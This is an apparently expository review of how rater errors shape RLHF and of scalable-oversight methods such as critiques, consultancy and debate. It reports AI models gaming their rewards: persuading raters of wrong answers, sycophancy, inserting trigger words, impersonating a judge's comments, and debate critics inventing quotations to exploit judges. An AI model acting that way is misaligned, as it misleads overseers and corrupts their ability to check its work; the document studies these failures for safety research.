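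Laypeople judging an answer about contract law or surgery may have little besides its tone, length and citations to judge by, and these cues tend to sway them all in the same direction. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers caught at most 9% of the errors in assertively written answers. If each of five workers had an independent 9% chance of catching an error, a majority vote would catch fewer than 1% of errors. Raters who have read the same model answer may also make the same mistakes, as the similar scores in Recchia and colleagues' second study suggest.

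A crowd can sometimes succeed even when its members' individual accuracy is low. Skilled non-experts scored 34% on GPQA's four-way questions. If they chose the right option 34% of the time on every question and each wrong option 22% of the time, the most popular choice in a large enough crowd would almost always be right. But if they knew the answers to some questions and were drawn to the same wrong option on others, adding people would only make the wrong option's lead clearer on those others. GPQA's average score doesn't show which pattern is closer to the truth. The test's creators selected the Diamond questions partly because most non-experts got them wrong, so the right answers could not have had a majority among those non-experts.

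None of these news experiments combined non-experts' verdicts on a model's specialist answers, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, reviewed 21 studies of fact-checking on social media and concluded that professionals keep an advantage in specialist knowledge, which matters especially in fields such as health. They compared trust, scale and impact but did not measure how accurate the verdicts were. They recommend having crowds check large volumes of content and experts review the claims that matter most.

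Developers could use a similar division of labour and send experts the answers on which raters disagree. This would catch many errors made by individual raters but miss mistakes that every rater accepts. To find some of those, experts also need to check a random sample of unanimous approvals. If they judged 200 and found 12 wrong, the developer could estimate that about 6% of unanimous approvals were errors.

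## What label errors do to a model trained on them

Some wrong labels survive pooling and expert checks and end up in the training data. In RLHF, they affect the language model through the reward model. If raters compared pairs of answers, the developer usually fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which here gives a strength to each answer instead of each AI model. While the language model trains, the reward model scores a great many answers that no rater has seen, so a general pattern in the raters' mistakes matters more than any single label.

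Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same weakness, because the labels are still its only evidence of which answer is better.

### Random errors

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but each label has a probability e of being reversed, whatever the answers look like. The share of labels that favour A is then

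p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If correct labels would favour answer A 90% of the time, but a random 30% of labels are wrong, the labels favour A only 66% of the time. Random errors at a rate e multiply the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, so they don't reverse the preference unless more than half the labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the ideal result of DPO training shows the same shrinkage.

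More data can make up for the weaker signal. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive an upper limit on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one. The limit is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − 2e) and to 1 ÷ √n, where e is the label error rate and n is the number of comparisons. Keeping the limit the same as with error-free labels takes 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as much data, which is 6.25 times as much when e is 0.3 and 25 times as much when e is 0.4. These multiples are only a rough guide, because the proof covers a simplified kind of model and a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate.

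Experiments show the same slow decline followed by a steep one. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels. They corrupted a chosen share of these labels, trained a smaller model on them, and measured how often the large model scored the trained model's answers above the original's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

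Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets. Reward models trained on the altered data kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and their predictions moved towards 50% but did not reverse. However, guessing gets half of all pairs right, so a model that kept 78.9% of a best accuracy of 70% would score about 55%, little better than chance.

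For right-or-wrong labels, the factor that corresponds to 1 − 2e is

J = 1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate

J is also the gap between how often raters approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones. It was only about 0.17 for Nahar and colleagues' unwarned participants judging subtle errors, counting "unsure" as approval. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to measure how much information noisy rewards contain. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, its analysis predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when J is zero and collapse when J is negative.

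Models differ in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Improvement after training doesn't prove that the labels were informative. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's score peaked at 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and at 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which programs work, so much of the score must have come from something other than the labels. Random rewards also raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They did little for other model families, and researchers still disagree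 about why.

### When raters favour persuasive mistakes

In practice, raters make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in one widely used collection are wrong, and argues that errors concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly models a non-expert who errs when two items look alike or when an important detail is hard to notice. More data will help if these errors are equally likely to favour either answer, but not if they consistently favour one kind of answer.

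Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer, and raters approve them at different rates.

| Kind of answer | Share of the model's answers | Share that raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 70% | 70% |
| Clumsy and wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Persuasive and wrong | 10% | 80% |

These raters label 69% of answers correctly. A second group errs at random 45% of the time, so it approves 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The next table shows, for each group, how likely plain right answers are to get a higher approval rate than persuasive wrong ones in a sample of labels.

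| Labels for each of the two kinds | Raters who err at random (55% accurate) | Raters swayed by persuasion (69% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76% | 21% |
| 100 | 92% | 5% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 0.05% |

With enough labels, a reward model trained on the less accurate raters' judgments learns to score correct answers higher, while one trained on the more accurate raters' judgments learns to score persuasive wrong answers higher. Collecting more labels from the more accurate raters only makes that error more certain.

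The next step of training magnifies this preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

share of an answer after training ∝ share before × e^(β × reward)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how strongly the developer optimizes for reward. In the example below, the reward for each kind of answer equals its approval rate.

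| β | Plain right answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Answers that raters approve | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 70% | 10% | 59% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 19% | 71% | 76% |
| 20 | 49% | 51% | 75% | 80% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

Light training makes the model more accurate, because it removes the clumsy mistakes that raters recognise. Heavier training replaces right answers with persuasive wrong ones. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who relied on these raters would think the model was steadily improving. The false approval rate more than doubles, even though the raters judge each kind of answer just as they did before. Developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, partly to avoid this.

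Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced similar failures in real training runs. They trained small models on arithmetic problems using an automatic checker with deliberate errors. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker approved any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write imitation program code with an invented result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker. When the checker instead approved any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to otherwise normal reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The initial false approval rate did not predict these outcomes, because it was low before the model began using the approved word.

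A human bias is less consistent than a rule that never fails. Gupta and Joshi note that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Raters who slightly prefer a confident tone may therefore do less damage than the "python" checker did, but a model can use a confident tone in almost any answer.

Shared misconceptions probably have a different effect. If raters all believe the same false date, the model may learn that date, but it learns nothing that it can exploit on other questions. The experiment closest to this case in Gupta and Joshi's survey replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

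### Raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained this way. One task used QuALITY, the reading test from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for most people to read in that time.

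In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Raters on both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

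| Task and source of reward | Rater error before RLHF | Rater error after | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' accuracy barely changed, but raters approved between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more of their answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise in those rates. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

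The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other or relied on irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the raters' simple tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for true correctness in a control experiment, the models became more accurate and false approvals rose much less.

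### What the attempted reproduction found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. On the reading task, neither reward model received the story. Their input contained only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

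The model that answered the questions saw only the opening of each story during training, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens. GPT-4o rated this too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could hardly produce more right answers, so the main way to increase its reward was to become more persuasive.

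Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model for general preferences. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. To separate the causes, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full text to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the missing text can't be the only cause of the original result.

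Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate. They argued that real raters often lack the time to check a long text, that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either, and that truncated inputs are common in practice. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions the restrictions, and that the earlier judges had other information to help them check an argument. Wen and colleagues' reasons also justify restricting the reward model better than they justify restricting the model being trained. A hurried rater might not read the story, but a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read it.

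The measurements of human raters still stand, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. Those measurements show that a model can become better at getting its mistakes past paid raters without anyone asking it to deceive them. The study is no longer good evidence that this happens in well-built RLHF, or of how large the effect would be. It may be most relevant to questions that the model can't answer and the rater can't check, since the faulty code created that situation.

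The programming result is less certain and may overstate or understate the effect. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused raters. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the coding model without these limits. The reward also only imitated raters' habits, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from their actual labels.

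### Agreement with the user

In this research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. It is a useful test of the theory because researchers can look for the bias in the labels, the reward model and the trained model.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used these to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The bias was small, but in the worked example a 10-point difference in approval was enough for heavy training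 to reverse the result.

The researchers also wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a response that corrected the user and one that convincingly agreed. The workers couldn't use the internet. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but still scored agreement higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had used a similar preference model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts.

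Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that training began. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three forms they measured declined. Biased labels therefore explain only part of the sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues help explain these mixed results. They prove that training increases sycophancy on a prompt only if responses that agree with the user have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than responses that correct the user. They then wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger number of attempts made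 sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the rest, so the same reward model can reinforce some of a user's mistakes while correcting others.

These experiments tested reward models, not the people who labelled the data. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. They don't test this, but Chandna and colleagues note that the known cases in released products came from training on feedback from users, not hired annotators. A hired rater has less reason to favour an answer because it agrees with the user, but one who shares the user's misconception would still approve the wrong answer.

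### Replacing raters with automatic checks

Developers now avoid some of these problems by training on tasks that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer or runs its code on a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models now rely on this method. Their survey can't show how much of the leading companies' training still depends on human labels, because it covers published research, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

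Automatic checkers make errors too. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Most often, the checker had rejected them because it did not recognise their language, format or notation. Tests for programs tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, researchers found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. False rejections slow learning and can lower the model's final accuracy, but false approvals are more dangerous if the model can learn to trigger them.

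Tasks in medicine, science and open-ended writing often have no single answer for a program to match, so developers increasingly use AI judges, sometimes with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. Some judges have weaknesses as crude as the "python" rule. In one experiment, a judge tended to approve responses that began with a stock phrase, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

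Many automatic checks also depend on human judgement. People write or approve the reference answers, tests and rubrics, and researchers train some automatic judges on human verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions. A mistake in a reference answer can do more harm than one careless label, because the checker applies it to every attempt at that question.

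The reward's error rates can change as the model learns, whether the reward comes from people or programs. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false approvals and false rejections on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For human raters, this means having experts recheck a sample of newly approved answers as training proceeds.

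## What rater limits imply for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable model. Today that supervisor might be a layperson judging an answer about chemistry, and later it could be a leading chemist. Experts can recheck newly approved answers only while the experts themselves can still tell which are right.

As a model improves, its wrong answers become rarer and harder to spot. If raters perform like Nahar and colleagues' unwarned participants, 45% of the answers they reject will be wrong when the model has a 12.7% error rate and its mistakes are conspicuous. If a newer model has a 4.5% error rate and its mistakes are subtle, only 12% of the answers they reject will be wrong.

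An aid is useful only if raters judge answers more accurately with it than without it. They should also do better than someone who accepts every answer the model gives, which becomes harder as the model improves. The advantage has to hold on harder questions too, where raters may struggle to follow both the aid and the answer.

Most experiments make accepting the model's answer look worse than it would in practice. They offer one right and one wrong answer and have a model argue for each equally often, so a judge who always believes the model scores 50%. This setup represents a worst case in which nobody knows whether the model is honest, but current models' own answers are right far more than half the time.

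### How critiques, consultancy and debate work

In the simplest kind of assistance, one model writes an answer, a second model lists its possible faults, and the rater checks each fault before judging the answer. This helps when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. For example, a rater might never think to test a program on an empty list, but can run the test in seconds once the second model suggests it. The second model can also list faults that don't exist, which the rater then has to recognise as false.

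In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this protocol in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst-case version of RLHF, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The chatbot in Recchia and colleagues' experiments was less adversarial because nobody had told it which answer to defend.

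Debate adds an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models, with each debater's reward depending on the judge's verdict. In Michael and colleagues' version, the questions were about a story that only the debaters could read, and a debate had four steps:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and gives a probability for each.
2. Two debaters, each assigned one answer, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
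3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. They can include short quotations from the story, which the software marks as genuine.
4. The judge updates the probabilities, then either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round.

The judge's score is

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Before the penalty, a judge scores −1 for assigning the right answer a final probability of 50%, −0.15 for 90%, and −3.3 for 10%. Judges therefore do best by reporting their real uncertainty and stopping when they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

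Supporters of debate hope that telling the truth will be the easier way for a model trained through debate to win, because an opponent would expose a lie. For this to work, lying convincingly has to be harder than refuting a lie, and the judge has to recognise a good refutation.

### Experiments with people from 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one- and two-turn debates, written and judged by people, on the QuALITY reading test. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Bowman and colleagues' experiment that year was more encouraging, though selective deference may explain much of its result.

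Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates and a story hidden from the judges. Their 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the evidence. Greater skill should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. With GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, the two protocols gave similar results, possibly because it was not yet good enough at either argument or deception.

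In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate had an advantage over consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. They also hid the story from the judges and marked genuine quotations. The human judges, who were trained and screened, were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with only the question and the possible answers. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive and fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

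Both positive results depend on the judge being unable to read the story. A debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence, so debate works partly as a search tool. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of this work that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Someone rating a chatbot's answer can often see all the relevant material and still not know how to interpret it.

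Khan and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo the full story and had it answer questions of this kind, and it was right 92.5% of the time. People who trusted an honest model's answer would therefore have done slightly better than those who judged debates. Debate has an advantage in these experiments when the judge can't assume that the model is honest.

Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code in 2024. In both cases, people could check an alleged flaw against material in front of them. But the models sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to critique, so improvements in critiques may only keep pace with the growing difficulty of finding errors.

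### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put 507 people recruited through Prolific in a position closer to that of a non-expert rater. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and exascale computers, and each offered one true and one false statement. For example, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

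The researchers first asked what each person believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed. They kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs to see whether a debate corrected more people than it misled. Participants chose one of the two specific statements and said how confident they were. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. They weren't allowed to look anything up. The table shows how their answers changed before any group discussion.

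| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
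| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

In the main debate group, almost five times as many people corrected a mistake as made a new one. Accuracy improved most among participants whose general belief was false, from 20.0% to 44.4%. In the consultancy group, slightly more people made a new mistake than corrected one, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Questioning a chatbot may therefore make a rater more confident without making them more accurate.

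The 16-point gain from debate is probably too high, because that group happened to start well below 50%. The two discussion groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before talking to anyone. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because only 80 people tried consultancy and the difference of about 10 points in final accuracy could be chance.

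Group discussion did little to improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked to one another and from 54.3% to 57.1% among those who talked to AI models. Combining separate verdicts worked better. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but had never voted together. The majority vote was right in 62.5% of groups. Three people who are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent errors would reach a correct majority 62.8% of the time, so the result is about what simple averaging would produce.

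Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the figure to 65.3%, compared with 45.8% for weighted votes before the debate. This was the highest accuracy of any method tested with people, but the improvement over an ordinary majority came from only two of the 72 groups. Individuals' confidence was also informative. In the main debate group and the group that talked to other people, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time. But only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level, so a developer who relied on them would need another way to label the rest.

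### How low 57.6% is

With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for the main debate group runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from random guessing. The combined figure of 58.6% is clearly above chance, but people still chose the false statement in about two of every five cases.

A developer could label a model's answers through debate, with one debater defending the model's answer and the other defending an alternative. If judges don't know which answer is the model's and are equally accurate whether that answer is right or wrong, we can estimate how reliable their labels would be. For the table, we assume that 10% of the model's answers are wrong.

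| Judge | Accuracy | Rejections that are correct | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in Carro and colleagues' main debate group | 57.6% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Three people in the same study, weighted by confidence | 65.3% | 17% | 5.6% |
| One person in Michael and colleagues' debates | 84% | 37% | 2.1% |
| One person in Khan and colleagues' debates | 88% | 45% | 1.5% |

Approving every answer would give 90% accuracy, higher than any judge in the table, but 10% of the approved answers would be wrong. Judges in debates with hidden stories would catch most of those errors, but more than half of the answers they rejected would be right. Carro and colleagues' individual judges would reject 44% of all answers and catch only slightly more than half of the errors. If these judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would need about 70 judges to reach 90% accuracy.

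Carro and colleagues' participants also did worse than AI models working alone. The researchers asked the same questions of five commercial models, all weaker than the debater, and each was right about 85% of the time or more before seeing any debate. Participants would have been far more accurate if they had accepted any one of these models' answers instead of reading two arguments and choosing between them.

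Debate did little to improve the AI models' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. None of the other three changed significantly, and the three small open-source models became less accurate. Instructing models to start from a particular belief also had mixed results, and expanding a panel from three models to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy.

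The questions may have exaggerated people's difficulties. Several of the false statements implied that Concorde never flew or that astronomers have never confirmed a planet outside the solar system, which a quick web search would disprove. People may do much better if they can check the debaters' claims. The reference answers are also open to question, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts verified them. One statement treated as true was that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which many specialists would probably qualify.

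### Using debate to label rewards

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for training a stronger model. Their judges were AI models, but they could see both the problem and the proposed answer, as a rater usually can. One model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model was free to agree or disagree with the answer, so its agreement could also be informative.

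In three of five model pairings, adding a critic reduced the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its critiques. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It had begun to summarise the critiques instead of testing them. People may do the same. Jain and colleagues' raters relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker's verdict.

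The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit. Further rounds changed few verdicts, so a developer labelling answers could ask for just one critique. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same three researchers added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of capability. Debate may therefore not help with the hardest questions, if the judge knows too little about them.

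### Debaters who exploit the judge

These results come from models not trained to win debates. Training gives a debater many chances to find arguments that the judge wrongly accepts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model as the judge that gave rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every answer. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate.

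The impersonation did not develop and accuracy did not fall when a critic received more reward if the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the final answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap to automatic checking. The stability may matter more than the extra two points, because a developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy has begun to fall.

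The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials it learned to write at length and won almost every debate, until the researchers imposed a limit of 150 words or fewer. They think exploitation is the normal outcome of debate training without such restrictions. When they made the judge weaker, the critic's arguments included invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. Some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit can also exclude valid criticism.

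The critic became even less honest in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026). It learned to condemn every solution harshly, and in longer debates it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more right answers. The solver still kept improving, perhaps because right answers were still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. The results shown come from one training run per protocol, but they suggest that debate can train a good solver even when the judge's verdicts would make poor correctness labels.

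More rounds of debate may help limit exploitation of the judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, simulated training by selecting the most successful of many attempts, and found that longer debates were more robust where the selected arguments had begun to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak, but not when it was stronger. These results are compatible with Elasky and colleagues' finding that later rounds add little, because the debaters in that study had not learned to exploit the judge.

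People are vulnerable to some of the same tactics. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or wording that dwelt on early impressions. Together, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four tactics' individual effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

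The figure may be too high for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated texts that had swayed at least one AI judge. But they wrote the instructions for these tactics themselves, and a model trained against human judges could find more effective tactics. About 30% of participants who read a manipulated debate could later identify which side had used the tactic, and they favoured that side less often than the other participants did (48% versus 63%).

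Judges named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side arguing for that answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, averaging about 52%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but there were only four stories, and the correct side spoke first in the same two throughout, so some of the difference may come from the stories. As in Michael and colleagues' study, the judges had not read the story, but here they could not ask questions, and the wrong suspect was the innocent character whom readers had found most suspicious. Hiding the text from the judge evidently doesn't guarantee that debate will work.

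### Improving human judgement

One of three conclusions researchers have drawn from these problems is that developers should help people judge better. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before they choose a side. Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. Nobody assigned them to reason that way, so better judges may have been more likely to mention such evidence.

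Carro and colleagues are more optimistic about people than about weaker AI judges, and their results support part of that view. Human judges changed their minds in the right direction much more often than in the wrong one, even on subjects they knew little about. But they started near chance, which left more room for improvement.

Juries might also help, provided that their members make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI models as judges of correctness. Its best panel of three scored 89.61%, only slightly more than the best single model's 89.55%, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues similarly found that discussion helped a panel of seven AI judges when its members were different models with different personas, but not when they were copies of one model. Human juries might need members with different training, since seven laypeople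 could all lack the same knowledge of chemistry.

### Asking people only what they can settle

Developers could reserve human judgement for questions that people answer reliably. In recursive debate, one model breaks a difficult claim into smaller ones and its opponent disputes one of them. The models repeat this until they reach a question that a person can settle, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in a document. A person could then help decide a dispute about a 200-page argument without reading all of it.

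Theorists try to design such debates so that honesty is the winning strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the danger that a dishonest debater will make an argument so complicated that the opponent can't find the false step. Even a protocol that solves this problem needs correct answers to the small questions. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. If people answer 95% of the small questions correctly, a debater who can predict which 5% they get wrong may steer the argument towards those questions, in which case the judges' average accuracy is a poor measure of how safe the debate is.

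Splitting up an argument doesn't always make the parts easy to judge. In a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, each person saw only one step of an argument. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

A random choice of checks prevents the model from choosing which questions the person sees. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks can justify accepting a claim. One of their examples is Freivalds' test, which checks whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, correctly. Instead of repeating the whole calculation, the person picks a random column r of zeros and ones and checks whether

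A × (B × r) = C × r

where C is the model's answer. If C is wrong, each test exposes the mistake with a probability of at least one half. If the person calculates correctly, a wrong answer therefore survives five tests at most 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time, however cleverly the model chose it.

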